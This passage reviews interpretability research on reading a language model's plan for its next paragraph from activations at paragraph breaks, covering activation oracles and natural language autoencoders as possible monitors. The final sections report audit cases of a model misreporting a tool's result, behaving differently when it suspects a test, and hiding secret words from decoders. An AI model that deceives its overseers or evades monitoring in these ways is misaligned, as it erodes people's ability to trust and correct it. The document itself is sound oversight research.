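Results on rhymes and reasoning steps show that some models can use a newline, but also that readable information at a newline can have no measurable effect. They don't show which is true of a paragraph's topic. A model can easily look up a rhyme from the last word of the first line, or a topic from a prompt that names it. But if the model has to infer the next topic from half an article, the break may be one of the few places that contain the result, and the model might rely on it more than it does in verse.

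A paragraph usually names its topic early. Once the model has written "Loan defaults", later tokens can attend to those words instead of the break. So if the model relies on the break, it probably does so most in the first sentence.

Neither paragraph-break paper changed or removed the activations at the break while leaving the original context in place. The story experiment steered a model in context, but at every token rather than at a single boundary.

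The main difficulty in designing such a test is finding suitable pairs of texts. The text before a break determines the activations there, so a single context can't provide two different states to swap. Researchers would need contexts that are almost identical but lead to different paragraphs, like Jacopin's pairs of poems. For instance, one prompt could ask for an article on types of loan, then defaults, then grants, and the other could reverse the last two. Both runs would be given the same first paragraph, word for word, and the next paragraph would be about defaults in one run and grants in the other.

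The researchers would then copy the break's activations, at all layers, from the grants run into the defaults run. To rule out an effect through the first word, they should start the next paragraph with the same neutral opening in every run, such as "It is also important to". If the model then wrote about grants even though the prompt specified defaults, the topic must have passed from the break to later tokens. If it wrote about defaults, either it didn't use the break to choose the topic or the prompt outweighed the copied activations.

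Blocking attention could distinguish between those explanations. The researchers would leave the activations unchanged but stop the new paragraph's tokens from attending to the break, to the list of topics in the prompt, or to both. As a control, they would block an ordinary comma in the first paragraph, because blocking any token may change the text slightly. If blocking the break alone made no more difference than blocking the comma, the model would not need the break. If the new paragraph kept its topic when either source was blocked but not when both were, the break would be a usable backup, as the newline is for rhymes in Gemma 3 27B.

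The same test should include prompts that give only a broad subject and no list of topics. The model could still infer the next topic again from the first paragraph, but if blocking the break often changed the topic of the new paragraph, that would be good evidence that the model works out the topic at the break and then relies on it. Gemma 2 9B would be a sensible first model to test, since transplants from its breaks work and it uses newlines in verse. Testing Llama 3.2 3B too would show whether the information the embedding map recovers affects what that model writes.

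## Language models trained to put activations into words

The transplant and the embedding map both lose information when they turn an activation into text. Two newer kinds of decoder use a language model trained for this step. Activation oracles answer questions about an activation, while natural language autoencoders describe it without being given a question.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to accept activations as part of its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for three open models and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. To ask about three activations from layer 18, for example, a researcher writes a prompt with the layer number, three question marks as placeholders, and a question such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each recorded activation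 v to the vector h of its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The added vector has the direction of v and the length of h, so activations from different layers are added at the same scale. The oracle then generates its answer as it would any other text.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. About 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, and 64,000 were questions about the instructions a model had received. In the other 600,000, the oracle had to write the tokens just before or just after those whose activations were recorded. It had to write the following tokens in half of these, and it received a single activation in half. If the two choices were independent, the oracle had to write up to 50 following tokens from one activation in about 150,000 examples, which is almost the same task as reading the next paragraph from the activation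 at a paragraph break.

The texts, however, were web pages and chat logs rather than the model's own writing. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that an oracle can predict such text from what came before, with little information about the model's state. They used the model's own chains of thought instead, much as Pochinkov and colleagues had Llama write the answers for the embedding map. This raised the average chance-adjusted score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.274.

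Another change raised the score more, from 0.244 to 0.310. Bauer and colleagues had a language model split each chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. The same method would suit paragraphs well, with the split at the double newline.

### Natural language autoencoders

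Oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody has a full list of what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by testing each description against the activation itself. They train two copies of the model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor:

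1. The researchers record an activation h from one layer, about two thirds of the way up in most of their Claude experiments.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which h, rescaled, takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which lacks the layers above the recorded one, reads only the description and outputs a vector ĥ.
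4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make this error small.

Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with lower error more likely. The finished autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. This is not comparable with the embedding map's 22%, because the map predicts a paragraph that does not exist yet.

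The verbalizer wrote nonsense without initial training, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce such lists from activations, so its descriptions usually include expectations about the coming text. But Opus had guessed the expectations in the training lists from the snippets. The verbalizer could therefore have learned to add a plausible forecast as a matter of style, and later training would remove the habit only if it made reconstruction worse.

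Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a direct check on forecasts for the open model Qwen3-8B. In a short final phase of training, a judge compared each description with the text so far and with four continuations of at most 40 tokens sampled from the model. The training rewarded specific claims that were correct and penalized false ones. Claims about the text so far became substantially more accurate, but the accuracy measure leaves out claims about the continuation, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts improved. When they applied the check throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague instead.

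### The four methods compared

| Method | What it reads | Training | Output | How it invents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | All layers at the break | None | Fluent paragraph | Follows a common opening to a common subject |
| Embedding map | Last 12 layers at the break | Linear map, 100,000 paragraphs | Vague, repetitive paragraph | SONAR fills in names and dates |
| Activation oracle | Usually one layer, one or more tokens | About 1 million examples; 10 to 90 GPU-hours | Fluent answer to a question | Answers even when it has little to go on |
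| Natural language autoencoder | Usually one layer, one token | Preparation, then reinforcement learning on two models | Several short notes | Adds false quotations and details |

The autoencoder takes by far the most compute to train. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors, or 576 GPU-hours. The oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 GPU-hours. An oracle can also answer an overseer's exact question, such as what the next paragraph will be about, but the question itself suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a subject that turns up in an unprompted description than to one the researcher has asked about.

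### Editing the description of a rhyme

Among the tests of the two decoders, the one most similar to reading at a paragraph break uses the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the newline after "grab it", the autoencoder's description included possible endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". It also misquoted the first line and mentioned a white jacket that is not in the prompt.

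To find out whether the model used the rabbit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference Δ between the two vectors. They then added it to the activation at the newline, at one layer:

h → h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The second line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Steering succeeded roughly half the time. With α at 0.5 or higher, "rabbit" no longer appeared in the completions, but fewer than 80% ended in "mouse" or "house" because some lines became partly incoherent. An α of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation, which is a large change.

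When the researchers replaced the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when made at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan. So the replacement may have failed in Opus because it was made at the wrong layer, although the plan may also be spread over several tokens.

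The steering may have succeeded simply by promoting the words "mouse" and "house", without affecting any plan. Both words were in the edited description, and neither rhymes with "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this explanation for "mouse". Their second experiment is less open to it. A system prompt showed a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single prompt token, and steering with the difference, produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. The edit named no number, so it must have worked by some means other than promoting the output word. However, this setup was fragile and did not replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

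### False details

Both decoders write fluently even when they are wrong. In one example from Bazzani and Mossing, the source text was an announcement of a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The basic autoencoder correctly described a university event promoting Korean, but placed it at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that the rate of false claims stays roughly flat during training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming them by other methods.

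Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, directly measured how often decoders make up details. They gave decoders the last-token activation from each of 250 one-sentence patient summaries and asked for the patient's name. The activation oracle named the right patient in 1% of cases and made up a name in 99%. Two other decoders trained on questions made up names in 87% and 90% of cases. Zhao and colleagues' own method first reconstructs the text, then has a separate model answer from the reconstruction. It made up names in 10% of cases and got 3% right, so it improves on the others mainly by usually leaving out names it cannot recover.

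The oracle was also mediocre at recovering the gist of texts of at most 64 tokens. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.59 for the new method. Forecasting the next paragraph is presumably harder, since the model had already processed these texts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more when it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. This check would work poorly at a paragraph break. The transplants from Gemma suggest that the next topic first becomes readable at the break, so a correct forecast might appear in the description there but not in the ones before it. Sampling several descriptions of the same activation would partly replace this check.

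### Blind spots

A decoder can also leave out information that the activation contains. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained on the activations of such a copy was worse at naming its secret than one trained on the original Qwen, although they had expected it to become a specialist in that secret. In the clearest condition, an oracle trained on the original named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on copies with a different secret and 35% for those trained on copies with the same secret.

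A linear probe could still find the word inside the failing oracles, so the information had reached them. Removing part of their fine-tuning in the middle layers made the word more likely again. The oracles may have learned to ignore the word because a concept present in every training example doesn't help distinguish one answer from another. An oracle trained on a model that writes only about health might then be less likely to report that the next paragraph is about health. The effect was smaller for copies trained to refuse any request for the word, on which all oracles did worse.

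Autoencoders can omit information for a different reason. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it explained 64% of the variance. An autoencoder that read 12 consecutive activations reached about 80%. A verbalizer can therefore get much of its reward by repeating recent text, and its description may omit a plan that accounts for little of the activation. Consistent with this, two of their tests found that descriptions became less informative about a book's historical period and about the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving.

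### Confidence

An overseer could tolerate frequent errors if the decoder indicated which answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether four oracles could do this, using 6,000 secret-word questions for each. The confidence the oracles stated, on a scale from 0 to 100, had almost no relation to their accuracy. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.40 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and it differed from accuracy by 56 to 78 percentage points on average. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B answered "100" almost every time.

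Agreement between repeated answers works much better. When Torrielli and colleagues sampled 20 answers at a temperature of 1 and used the share that matched the most common answer as the confidence, the AUROC rose to between 0.72 and 0.89. Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least 80% of ten samples agreed, which raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases. For paragraphs, however, repeated answers can agree and still be wrong, because a decoder that guesses the usual next topic will guess it consistently.

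The oracle did best when it had to choose from a list of the 20 possible words. Its accuracy was then 53% to 65%, compared with 22% to 43% for free answers, and its AUROC was at least 0.92. A monitor that looks for a few prohibited subjects has such a list, but it would also need a "none of these" option, because the great majority of paragraphs would be about none of those subjects.

### Why a strong decoder makes the guessing problem worse

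A powerful probe may predict the next paragraph from only a summary of the preceding text. An oracle is especially capable of this because it is a copy of the model writing the article and can work out a likely continuation much as the original would. A correct answer therefore would not show whether the oracle had read a plan from the activation or generated one itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this concern about their verbalizer, which might infer things that the activation does not encode.

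Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues ran the obvious control, training a copy of the model on the same questions with the preceding text in place of the activations. It performed similarly, but they were too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. They come closest to forecasting in their test of whether a model is about to backtrack in its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the final token's activation alone and 2.10 from the last 50 tokens' activations. The second score was somewhat better than that of Qwen3-8B, which answered the same question from the full text. Qwen had no special training for this, so part of the oracle's lead may come from its training. The low score from one token suggests that reading a whole paragraph from a single break may be difficult.

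Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's native language, age group or historical period better from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself, under almost every wording of the question. The activations evidently held information that Qwen did not report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with the descriptions. They also cite *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), in which activation decoders were no better than a reader of the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

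A good guess is as useful for monitoring as a reading of the activations, but if the text-only copy does equally well, the overseer doesn't need the activations.

### Public decoders for a first test

A search found no published runs of these decoders on paragraph breaks, but the models needed for one are available. Karvonen and colleagues released oracles for Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.3 70B and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, which is from the model family used in the 2024 transplants. Torrielli and colleagues added one for Qwen3.6-27B and used a community-made oracle for Gemma 3 27B. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an interactive site, offers autoencoders for Gemma 27B at layer 41 and Llama 70B at layer 53, with a demonstration on rhyme planning. None of these decoders reads Llama 3.2 3B, which the embedding map used, but an oracle for such a small model should take little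 compute to train.

For oracles, Gemma 2 9B is again a good first choice, but the choice of layer needs care. Torrielli and colleagues read secret words best a quarter of the way up this model, whereas in the splicing experiment, a paragraph's topic appeared mostly between 60% and 83% of the way up. The oracle's training included activations from within that range, at 75%. For autoencoders, Gemma 3 27B is a good choice because overwriting its newline can change a rhyme, and layer 41 is above the point where influence over the rhyme shifts from the last word to the newline.

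### Noticing what a model is about to write

The proposed use is to catch an unwanted paragraph before the model writes it. Some results from Anthropic's audits are encouraging. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and in five such transcripts the descriptions mentioned that language well before the switch. In other cases, the descriptions gave no advance warning. When Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result and reported a different number, signs of deception appeared only at the misreported number, not at earlier tokens. In a blackmail test, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but descriptions of the adjacent tokens did not mention this.

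Another obstacle is that autoencoders take hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, which Anthropic considers impractical for large-scale monitoring. Reading only the activations at paragraph breaks would help, but a 500-token description is still five times as long as a 100-token paragraph. An overseer could instead let the model write the paragraph and check it before releasing it. A forecast would need some advantage over this, such as a shorter delay or evidence of a motive that isn't apparent in the finished text.

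None of these studies specifies the accuracy a monitor would need, but a simple calculation shows the scale. Suppose that one paragraph in 1,000 is harmful, and that a decoder flags 90% of harmful paragraphs and 1% of harmless ones. The 1% is about the rate of false positives in Bazzani and Mossing's test for fabricated information. In 100,000 paragraphs, the decoder would flag 90 harmful and 999 harmless ones, so the share of correct alarms would be

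90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

If every alarm stopped the model, there would be 11 mistaken interruptions for each justified one. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. If an alarm only triggered a check of the finished paragraph, it might be acceptable for only 8% of alarms to be correct, since the overseer would be checking about 1% of all paragraphs. The share of harmful paragraphs that the decoder misses would then matter more.

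The embedding map finds a related subject 76% of the time, which suggests it would miss too much for either purpose. The secret-word tests cannot be used to measure the missing false-alarm rate, because every model in them has a secret.
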